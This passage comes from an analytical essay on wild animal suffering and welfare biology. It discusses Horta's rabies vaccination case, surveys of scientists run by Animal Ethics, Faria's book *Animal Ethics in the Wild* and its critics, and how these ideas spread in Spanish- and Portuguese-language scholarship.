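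The last condition makes Sapontzis's limit on the duty to prevent predation a research question. An intervention can meet this condition even if it might go wrong, as long as the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms. Requiring safety as well would, on a natural reading, rule out an intervention with a good average result but a small chance of disaster.

Two sciences already study parts of welfare biology's subject. Animal welfare science grew out of public concern about farm animals, and it has mostly studied animals in captivity or those that people harm directly, for example by hunting. Its methods can show that a hungry animal is suffering, but not what in an ecosystem makes it hungry. Ecologists study that, along with survival, behaviour and population growth, but rarely ask how any of it feels to the animals. Animal Ethics suggests that early work in welfare biology could consist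 largely of rereading published ecological studies for what they imply about well-being.

In *The Case for Welfare Biology*, Soryl, Moore and colleagues (2021) argue against widening either of the existing fields instead, because neither was designed to find out how wild animals fare when humans are not involved. The four researchers, all at the University of Otago in New Zealand and one of them a zoologist, credit Horta and Faria among others with questioning the belief that conservation already looks after wild animals. They want the new science to promote welfare as well as study it. Conservation biology also has a practical aim, so welfare biology can have one and still be a science, though the aim gives researchers a stake in finding interventions that work.

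### Rabies vaccination as a test case

Vaccination against rabies is the group's best example of large-scale help that people already give to wild animals. Horta described the method in *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering* (2018), a talk in London to followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Staff hide the vaccine in biscuits that smell and taste good to the animals, then drop them from helicopters or put them in dispensers that release one at a time, so that no animal takes too many. Scientists had been studying the method since at least the 1980s, and Horta said that rabies had disappeared from many countries and wide areas of North America.

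The programmes were meant to protect people, their pets and their livestock. Horta argued that they also spare thousands of wild animals a horrible death, and that people could do much more if they cared about the animals themselves. The programmes are good evidence that help on this scale is feasible for mammals that take bait, but not that anyone could help newly hatched fish, which make up far more of Horta's total.

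A member of the audience asked whether the vaccinated animals would not simply die of something else. Horta answered that some ways of dying are much worse than others, and that the animals also gain some extra life. Suppose a programme prevents k cases of rabies among foxes. Let r be the suffering that rabies would have caused each fox, d the suffering in the death it dies later instead, w its net well-being in the extra time, and x the net effect on all other animals. The programme does more good than harm if

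k(r − d + w) + x > 0

Monitoring the disease can give an estimate of k, but a welfare biologist would still have to measure the other terms. Death from rabies may well be worse than most other deaths, but a fox that escapes it might starve slowly, and its extra months may not be good. The last term is the hardest to estimate because surviving foxes eat other animals and have cubs, and a growing population may run short of food. Animal Ethics suggests combining help with contraception where numbers might rise, and calls for more research on how vaccination affects other animals.

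### Recruiting biologists

Horta told his London audience that philosophers and ethicists had written much of the literature so far, and that "we need biologists". Animal Ethics was studying how other new sciences had become established, and was drafting research projects and university courses that biologists could take over. He expected welfare biology to start with vertebrates to help it gain acceptance. Once the field was respectable, it could move on to invertebrates.

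Animal Ethics later defended a similar approach to choosing questions. It considers whether suffering exceeds well-being in a population or an ecosystem to be a foundational question, but says the priority for now should be topics that scientists and the public will readily support. That is a sensible way to build a field, but studies of city birds or vaccinated foxes could go on for years without showing whether Horta was right about the small, short-lived animals that worried him most.

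Animal Ethics first interviewed 15 experts in biology, veterinary science and environmental studies from Europe, the United States, Mexico and Brazil to find suitable topics. According to its report *Scientists' attitudes towards improving the welfare of animals in the wild* (2020), most of them supported most forms of help, but only under certain conditions. The most common conditions were that humans had caused the harm and that sound research had ruled out worse side effects. The biologists knew little about animal welfare science.

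A larger survey followed, which Horta ran with Maria Salazar and Darren Chang. Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020) describes three imaginary research projects, each meant to benefit the animals themselves. The first would develop a vaccine for a painful disease in a species that is not threatened. The second would study how to reduce harm to animals living in cities, and the third how to help animals survive extreme weather. Between October 2018 and June 2019 the team emailed 3,905 scholars in the life sciences, of whom 111 completed the questionnaire. The scholars answered as follows:

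| | Urban animals | Vaccination | Extreme weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project would produce important and useful knowledge | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| Fellow scholars are likely to support it | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Departments at their university are likely to support it | 62% | 56% | 73% |
| They foresee obstacles | 51% | 68% | 52% |

Another 226 students, whom volunteers had recruited at their own universities, gave similar answers. Both groups mentioned lack of money more than any other obstacle. Objections to interfering with nature made up 10 per cent of the obstacles scholars named for the weather project and 6 per cent for vaccination.

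Only 2.8 per cent of the scholars replied, so these figures are weak evidence about biologists in general. Animal Ethics thinks sympathetic scholars were more likely to reply, and it asked about colleagues and departments to correct for this. This corrects only part of the bias, because people who like an idea may overestimate how many others do. The questions were also easy to agree with, since a scientist can expect a project to produce useful knowledge without wanting anyone to act on it.

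One biologist who had reservations wrote that animal welfare would not be an appropriate justification for a study in a biology department, but that the weather project would be "strongly supported all around" if the researchers presented it as ecology and evolution. This suggests that biologists might be willing to collect the data welfare biology needs even if they reject its purpose.

The replies were also unevenly distributed. Scholars in Spain, Portugal and Latin America received 1,510 of the emails and returned 74 of the 111 questionnaires, a response rate of about 5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent elsewhere. Of those 74, 27 came from Colombia. Animal Ethics wrote to these scholars in their own languages, which may have helped, though it did the same in France and received only two replies to 186 emails. In Spain it received three replies to 162 emails. The interest the survey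 found in the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking world was mostly in Latin America rather than in Spain, where Horta and Faria had done most of their work.

In the same year Animal Ethics published a free guide, *Introduction to wild animal suffering*, for animal advocates and natural scientists. Horta and Dorado were among its seven authors. Eight of its 26 chapters are about academic work. The guide proposes starting with closely monitored pilot projects in cities, then moving to farmland and finally to wilder places.

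### Elephants, ecosystems and the dispute with environmentalism

Towards the end of the London talk, Horta gave an example of the larger questions he hoped biologists would study. Killing elephants may be bad for the elephants, he said, but they eat enormous amounts of vegetation. Without them, tiny invertebrates would eat that vegetation and have vast numbers of young, and larger invertebrates would eat those. Removing elephants could therefore increase suffering among small animals.

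Conservationists also want to keep elephants, but for different reasons, so the agreement could easily end. In an article published the same year, Horta contrasted elephants with whales. Whales also eat food that smaller animals might have eaten, but their faeces fertilise the plankton that a great many small animals depend on, so protecting whales might increase suffering. He expected similar complications with elephants and recommended looking at each case separately.

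The elephant argument also depends on the small animals' lives being bad on balance. Groff and Ng's correction matters more here than for vaccination. If the invertebrates are not sentient, their numbers make no difference, and if their lives are good on balance, the argument favors having fewer elephants. Horta's example makes a good case for research, but nobody could yet base a policy on it.

His article asks how far environmentalists must oppose helping wild animals, and finds less conflict than one might expect. He distinguishes three environmentalist views:

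- Ecocentrists value ecosystems. They have reason to oppose interventions that would transform an ecosystem, but not the rescue of a trapped deer or help for animals in cities.
- Those who value naturalness, whom Horta calls naturocentrists, object only where nature is still more or less untouched. That leaves large areas in which people could help.
- Biocentrists value every living thing. Horta thinks they should support intervention strongly, because most living things die prematurely.

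The first two points are convincing, but they do not resolve the disagreement about wild places. The third is weaker. The main way to prevent so many early deaths is to reduce the number of births. If being alive is good in itself, as some biocentrists hold, even a short life contains some good, and it is unclear why those biocentrists should want to prevent it. Horta replies that biocentrists care about what is good for living things, not about how many there are. But he still has to show that a short life is bad for the organism that lives it, which is hard to do without appealing to suffering.

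In *It's Splitsville*, Faria and Paez (2019) argue that animal ethics and environmental ethics are incompatible and that we should reject environmentalism. Faria (2022) restates the argument in Spanish in *Réquiem por un mito*. She defines animal ethics as the view that only sentient beings matter morally, and environmental ethics as the view that some non-sentient things, such as plants, species or ecosystems, matter too. These views cannot both be true, but they can still recommend the same action in many cases because both give moral weight to sentient beings.

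Her main example of a conflict is the return of predators to places where deer are eating too many plants. The predators kill some of the deer and frighten the others away from open ground into places with little food, where they may starve. Environmentalists sometimes favour this to restore the vegetation, but for the deer it is a disaster. Faria argues that environmentalists then face a dilemma:

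1. They may accept such harm to animals, and withhold help from them, but refuse to treat humans in the same way. If speciesism is unjustified, this is inconsistent.
2. They may treat humans in the same way. They would then have to let disasters and diseases take their course, and would face Horta's 2015 objection to holism, that it would justify killing people to protect ecosystems.

Faria's way out is to protect natural things only where this does not conflict with the basic interests of sentient individuals.

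Horta's position is compatible with this, because he asks how often the two sides will disagree in practice, while Faria and Paez ask whether one person can consistently hold both theories. But Horta invites environmentalists to cooperate wherever their values allow it, and Faria says that those values are mistaken.

One possible answer from environmentalists is that the two camps are less separate than the argument supposes. Animal ethicists who add up welfare have often agreed with environmentalists that some culling is justified, and defenders of animal rights have opposed both groups. Kopnina and Gray, in *Uniting Ecocentric and Animal Ethics*, want to combine the two approaches in conservation and in the care of domestic animals. Faria could reply that people who hold a combined theory must still decide what to do about the deer.

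Palmer's relational account offers another answer, but it still has trouble with humans to whom nobody has any ties.

I think the best answer is to give ecosystems only a modest value. Someone could hold that sentient beings come first, that it is wrong to kill any of them to restore a landscape, and that ecosystems still count for something when the stakes for individuals are small. People already accept this for humans, for instance when a nature reserve stops them from building a house with a better view. Applying the same rule to animals is consistent, which avoids the first half of the dilemma, and has none of the terrible consequences in the second. The view still counts as environmental ethics on Faria's definitions, because it gives some value to things that are not sentient. But anyone who held it would refuse to bring back the predators and would let Animal Ethics vaccinate the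 deer.

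## Faria's book and the spread in Spanish and Portuguese, 2021 to 2026

Cambridge University Press published Faria's *Animal Ethics in the Wild* in print in 2022 and online in January 2023. Its subtitle is almost the same as that of the thesis she defended in 2016. In his review, Josh Milburn (2023) credits Kyle Johannsen with the first book-length case for intervention but calls Faria's "surely the most detailed".

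Faria (2023) sets out the argument in the book's *Introduction*. In outline:

1. Suffering is bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without causing more bad things, and without endangering anything of similar or greater importance, they ought to do it.
3. Many wild animals suffer greatly, and people can prevent some of this on those terms.
4. So people ought to prevent it.

Step 2 comes from Singer's case of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will muddy their clothes doing so. Faria replaces the child with a chimpanzee and asks whether that makes a difference. She then gives the real example of the primatologist Jane Goodall. When polio paralysed some of the chimpanzees Goodall was studying, she sent for vaccine and fed it to the others in bananas.

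The real example is less useful than the imaginary one because the disease had probably come from humans. Goodall blamed a local doctor who knew of polio among people and had not given out the vaccine. Palmer, who thinks people owe help mainly where they have ties or caused the harm, could agree that they owed help in this case. The imaginary chimpanzee that falls into a pond by itself is a harder case for her.

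To extend her argument from one chimpanzee to wild animals in general, Faria argues against the idyllic view of nature. She addresses a weak version, that wild animals typically have good lives, because refuting it also refutes the stronger claim that their lives are very good. According to Milburn, she estimates total suffering by using death as a proxy. This has the same weakness as Horta's population argument, since many of the young may die before they can feel anything. But Faria says the reasons to help would remain strong even if suffering did not predominate, and Milburn agrees that she probably doesn't need to claim that it does. Step 3 requires only that there is a lot of suffering and that people can prevent some of it.

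Faria calls this a minimal case, compatible with any moral theory that includes duties to help. People who accept it may still disagree about how much the duty requires. Milburn doubts that people have a duty to help distant wild animals at all. If they do, he suspects it is not a duty of justice, so nobody may violate an animal's rights to fulfil it. As he puts it, "we cannot shoot the lion to save the gazelle". He also thinks that the state should leave the task to others, and that people have more reason to help farmed animals even if there is more suffering in the wild.

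### Whether intervention would work

Faria spends most of the book answering objections. She sorts many of them using a scheme that the economist Albert Hirschman devised for arguments against social reform. A perversity objection is that intervention would increase suffering, a futility objection is that it would change nothing, and a jeopardy objection is that it would endanger something else of value.

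Against the first two she uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed to detect bias towards the status quo. The test is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would also be bad to change it in the other. Faria asks critics whether they would object to a project that aimed to increase suffering in nature. If they expect that project to backfire or fail too, they seem to favour the status quo. If they expect it to succeed, they accept that people can change nature, and must explain why people could not also change it for the better.

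The test works well against anyone who thinks that suffering is already as low as it could be. It works less well against someone who simply can't predict what will happen. Suppose a project would reduce suffering by b with probability p, and otherwise increase it by h. Its expected benefit is

pb − (1 − p)h

A critic with no idea what to expect might set p at ½ and treat b and h as equal, which makes the expected benefit zero. The same critic would also put the expected effect of a project to increase suffering at zero, which reflects ignorance rather than a preference for the status quo. Critics who think people could deliberately make things worse can also easily explain why, because damage is easier than repair. Poisoning a lake, for example, takes far less knowledge than improving the lives of everything in it.

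Delon and Purves (2018) take this kind of position in *Wild animal suffering is intractable*. They accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but argue that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict whether intervention would reduce or increase it. They examine two proposals that rely on gene editing, and ask for models that could predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and animals' well-being.

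In *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively* (2023), Horta and Dayron Teran, both at Santiago de Compostela, defend much smaller measures, such as rescuing animals from extreme weather, vaccinating them, and helping those that live around people. They argue that these measures avoid both the objection that nothing can be done and the main moral objections to intervening. This seems right, at least for these measures, because some vaccination programmes already work and helping city pigeons doesn't damage wilderness.

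Part of their evidence is the Animal Ethics survey of scientists and students. Animal Ethics goes further in *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023), saying the survey shows that scepticism about helping is misguided. But the survey asked about research projects, so the answers cannot show that helping would work. The rabies programmes are much better evidence of that.

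Horta and Teran also describe uncontroversial measures that may reduce total suffering across an ecosystem. Delon and Purves's demand for predictive models still applies at that scale. The two papers are largely compatible, because people can help some animals now even though nobody yet knows how to reduce most of the suffering.

Faria gave her own answer to the objection that helping wild animals is futile in *La ética de la intervención en la naturaleza* (2022), an article about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. She cites an estimate by the conservation group WWF that the fires killed or seriously harmed three billion animals, not counting fishes and invertebrates. Volunteers rescued koalas and wombats, and the authorities dropped food from the air. Nobody thought these efforts pointless just because most of the animals were beyond help, and rescue mattered enormously to the animals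 that escaped.

Faria's answer to the risk that interventions will backfire is stricter than it needs to be. She says people should intervene only when they have all the relevant information about the likely effects and can reasonably expect them to be good. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everything, including the rescues, food drops and vaccinations that she recommends as low-risk. A more workable rule would require more knowledge for interventions that are larger and harder to reverse.

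In *Wild animals suffer, too. Should we help them?*, a post on the publisher's blog, Faria (2023) warns against concentrating too much on practical questions, because she thinks people's moral attitudes are the greatest obstacle to helping wild animals. She may be right about rabies, since a method for preventing it already exists. But there is no method yet for helping newly hatched fish, so a change of attitude could do little more than lead people to fund research.

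### Ecosystems, sovereignty and ties

Jeopardy objections appeal to the value of species, ecosystems or untouched nature. Faria says that anyone who makes such an objection must show that the status quo is the best state for the value they care about, and that this value matters more than the animals' well-being. Milburn rightly finds the first requirement too strong. Someone can oppose a repair that would damage a painting without thinking the painting is perfect.

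Faria replies mainly with a dilemma she and Paez had already put to environmentalists, in which they must accept either speciesism or letting humans suffer for the sake of ecosystems. Milburn expects some environmentalists to accept one of the two, but agrees that having to do so should make them hesitate.

After the fires, the Australian government listed the native species in most urgent need of help. In the bushfire article, Faria imagines two animals in the path of the flames, with equally long and good lives ahead of them. One is the last of its species, and the other belongs to a species with a thousand members left. Both would lose equally much by dying, so from the animals' point of view both have the same claim to rescue. A conservationist can reply that the extinction of the species is a further loss. Faria's example does not refute this, but it shows that the further loss is not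 a loss to the animal.

The Canadian theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka object to intervention on political grounds. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they compare communities of wild animals to sovereign states. They think wild animals are competent to manage their own lives, so humans should protect their habitats and interfere as little as possible. But they accept that wild animals depend on their habitats, and that humans have a duty to make sure the animals get what they need from them. Faria argues that preserving a habitat in which most of the young starve, get sick or are killed by predators does not fulfil this duty. She thinks humans should improve the habitat instead, which she calls environmental enhancement. She compares it to humanitarian intervention in a state whose people are in danger.

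Faria's appeal to a duty that Donaldson and Kymlicka already accept is a strong reply, and Milburn calls it clever. Her comparison with humanitarian intervention is weaker. Humanitarian intervention should end once the state can protect its people again, but mass early death is normal in many wild populations, so intervention on their behalf would never end. Sovereignty exists to prevent such permanent outside control. Faria could answer that a community which loses nearly all its young was never competent. But then sovereignty is the wrong model for these animals, and the comparison with states supports neither Faria nor Donaldson and Kymlicka.

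Faria argues against Palmer by imagining a team that is rescuing animals from a fire and learns that humans did not cause it. If people have a duty to help only the victims of human action, she argues, the team should stop work and put the rescued animals back. Palmer can reply that the team should not put them back, because taking them in made them dependent on it. But she must still accept that the team may go home and leave the remaining animals to burn, which most people would find hard to accept. Milburn has some sympathy for Palmer and points out that a reader can avoid Faria's conclusion by denying any duty to benefit distant strangers, even when doing so would take little sacrifice. Such a reader would also have to reject the conclusion usually drawn from the drowning child example, that distance makes no difference to the duty to help.

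In a generally admiring review, *Catia Faria. Animal Ethics in the Wild*, Christopher Bobier (2023) asks what the duty requires of someone who lives in a city, far from any wilderness. He also asks whether Faria must defend zoos, where deer are safe from starvation and mountain lions.

The most likely answer for a city dweller is to give money to research or support public vaccination programmes, much as Singer's readers give to aid agencies. The argument for zoos is weak even if captivity does the deer no harm. Where food limits a population, removing one deer leaves more food for the others, so another fawn may survive in its place. The zoo then improves one deer's life at great expense and leaves about as many deer in the wild as before.

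At least six English-language academic journals reviewed the book. Tristan Katz recommended it in 2023 to anyone who doubts the philosophical basis for intervention. Kristine Hill reviewed it for *Society & Animals* in 2024 and Corinne Persinger for *Environmental Ethics* in 2025. These reviews are better evidence of wider attention than the ten endorsements on the publisher's page, half of which came from two of Faria's thesis supervisors, two of her examiners and a co-director of UPF-CAE. Palmer's endorsement carries more weight because she disagrees with the book's conclusion.

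### Books, journals and teaching in Spanish

Horta wrote for a much wider public in *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, which the Madrid publisher Plaza y Valdés brought out in 2017. Routledge published an English version, *Making a Stand for Animals*, in 2022. The book explains speciesism and sentience, describes how people use animals, and argues for veganism. For example, Horta estimates that for each plate of chicken, a bird suffers for nine days on a farm and loses two years of life. If the meal takes 24 bites, that is nine hours of suffering per bite.

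Later chapters of Horta's book argue that people should help animals, including those in the wild, as well as avoid harming them. In *Defendiendo a los animales*, Alejandro Villamor (2019), a secondary-school philosophy teacher, calls the book a worthy successor to Singer's *Animal Liberation* and wants schools to make it compulsory reading. Yet his six-page review mentions suffering in the wild only in the title of one of Horta's articles. The book may well have made more readers familiar with speciesism without making them think about hunger or disease in nature. At least three other Spanish-language journals reviewed it, so academics noticed it, but this doesn't show that anyone taught it.

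Faria's bushfire article appeared in May 2022 in *Animal Ethics Review*, UPF-CAE's journal, in the same issue as an article by Paez. The journal gives Spanish-speaking readers free access to a full survey of the objections, which they lacked in 2010. Because Faria belonged to the centre, her article is evidence of the centre's output but little evidence of interest elsewhere.

Mat Rozas of Santiago, Ángeles Cancino Rodezno of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and Horta published *Las éticas centradas en el sufrimiento y sus implicaciones* (2021) in a journal of the University of Zulia in Venezuela. They defend views that give preventing suffering priority over promoting happiness. They ask readers to imagine a month of the worst possible suffering and a month of the faintest possible pleasure, and to consider whether it would be better to raise the pleasure to the greatest possible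 or reduce the suffering to the faintest possible. Many people would reduce the suffering.

This choice is weaker support than it looks, because the worst suffering may be more intense than the greatest pleasure, in which case someone who gave equal amounts of each equal weight would make the same choice. Their second case avoids this problem by stipulating equal amounts. Many people would refuse to make one stranger suffer to give another an equal amount of enjoyment. But they may refuse because they accept a rule against harming people, not because of how bad they think suffering is.

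The article is mainly about how humans use animals, but its conclusion also matters for wild animals. If each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of enjoyment, then nature is bad on balance whenever wS > E, where S and E are total suffering and enjoyment. If w is 10, nature is bad on balance whenever suffering exceeds a tenth of enjoyment. Anyone who accepts a high w has less need to settle the question that Ng's mistake reopened.

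Animal Ethics also published its textbook in Spanish, as *Introducción al sufrimiento de los animales salvajes* (2020). In 2019, Faria lectured on nature and ethics after Darwin at the National Autonomous University's Institute of Geography in Mexico City. These are openings for the subject in Latin America, but members of the group or their organisation created all of them.

### Portugal and Brazil

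Faria worked in Portugal for several years before moving to Madrid. According to her entry on Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese national register of researchers' CVs, she became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Minho in October 2016 and began coordinating its applied ethics group in September 2018. She supervised Lara André Mendonça's master's thesis there on sentience and politics, completed in 2019, and gave a talk on welfare biology at the University of Porto that year. The record shows research and supervision at Minho, but no regular course on wild animals.

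Most of the work on wild animal suffering in Brazil is connected to Luciano Cunha. He took his master's degree and doctorate at the Federal University of Santa Catarina, where philosophers had been studying Singer's practical ethics since 1992, and he has coordinated Animal Ethics' work in Brazil since 2019. His 249-page introduction to animal ethics came out in Curitiba in 2021. He also wrote a chapter on wild animal suffering for a Brazilian conference volume, to which Horta contributed a chapter on sentience. Cunha helped prepare the textbook that appeared in Portuguese as Ética Animal's *Introdução ao sofrimento dos animais selvagens* (2023).

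Arthur Genovez (2023) wrote *Ética, biologia do bem-estar e as razões para se prevenir o sofrimento* for his undergraduate degree in biology at Santa Catarina, under Cunha's supervision. Horta had told his London audience five years earlier that the subject needed biologists, and now a biology department had accepted a thesis on it. But this was only one undergraduate thesis, and Cunha was the Brazilian coordinator of Animal Ethics, so it does not show that biologists had started a research programme on the subject.

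Another Brazilian article, *Modelo avaliativo de intervenções, ferramentas e tecnologias para reduzir o sofrimento*, proposes six dimensions for comparing ways to help wild animals. It stresses the need for better evidence and for a balance between effectiveness, feasibility and moral justification. A common scale would help the group compare options as different as a vaccine that certainly helps a few foxes and a genetic change that might help billions of fish. However, most proposals have very little evidence behind them, which limits how reliable their scores can be.

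The best sign that the ideas have spread further is a law book. *Reflexões de Direito e Ética Animal* (Lourenço and Oliveira, 2025) opens with an essay by Daniel Braga Lourenço on animal suffering and the paradox of natural evil. His next essay is on the species overlap argument, Horta's name for the argument that some humans also lack the capacities people cite to exclude animals. Writing about natural evil does not commit Lourenço to intervention, but the topic and the vocabulary now appear in a book for Brazilian lawyers that the group did not publish.

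### Critical animal studies

Many Latin American scholars of animals belong to a different tradition, critical animal studies, which starts from power and exploitation. Horta defines speciesism as unjustified worse treatment, so one can test for it by comparing how someone treats two individuals with similar interests. Iván Darío Ávila Gaitán, of the National University of Colombia, finds such definitions too abstract. In his introduction to *Debate sobre los “seres sintientes”* (2024), a collection by Jérôme Lamy, Evelyne Pieiller and colleagues, he describes speciesism as a worldwide order of power made up of farms, slaughterhouses, zoos and laboratories. This order keeps animals subordinate and produces the division between human and animal that seems to justify it.

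The choice of definition matters for wild animals. When a large fish eats a young cod, no institution controls the cod or profits from its death, so Ávila's account gives no obvious reason to connect the cod's suffering with speciesism. Horta's account makes that connection if someone would rescue a human in a similar position but not the cod. But Horta's definition does not explain why speciesism is so widespread or who gains from it, which anyone who wants to close slaughterhouses needs to know.

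The two accounts can both be true, since an unjustified attitude can also serve powerful institutions. Ávila draws on Regan and Francione, and argues that all animals have rights to life, bodily integrity and freedom. Starvation threatens animals' lives just as slaughter does, but it remains an open question whether these rights require people to help animals or only to leave them alone. Palmer and Faria disagree over much the same question.

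Faria has worked in both traditions. She contributed a chapter on equality and priority to *Política Animalista*, a 2016 collection from Bogotá edited by Ávila. In 2017 she published an article on feminism and antispeciesism in the *Revista Latinoamericana de Estudios Críticos Animales*, and in 2019 she helped to organise a European conference on critical animal studies at Pompeu Fabra. Judging by their titles, neither the chapter nor the article is about wild animals, so they are better evidence of contact between the two groups than that critical animal studies has taken up wild animal suffering.

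Her bushfire article does address an objection that scholars of power are likely to raise, that intervention would repeat colonialism. Faria answers that colonisers dominate one population for the benefit of another, whereas helping wild animals would transfer resources from humans to animals. This contrast is too simple, because colonial governments often claimed to rule for the good of their subjects, and some officials believed it. She has a better answer to the related charge that people would help only to feel good about themselves. She argues that if this were a reason not to help wild animals, it would also be a reason not to rescue animals from farms.

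Faria also denies that intervention would be paternalistic, arguing that animals would presumably choose to avoid natural harms if they understood them. This is convincing for vaccinating foxes against rabies, which doesn't override any choice the foxes have made. It is less convincing for contraception or for turning predators into plant-eaters, because humans would then decide what kinds of lives animals lead, and the animals could not tell them if they were wrong.
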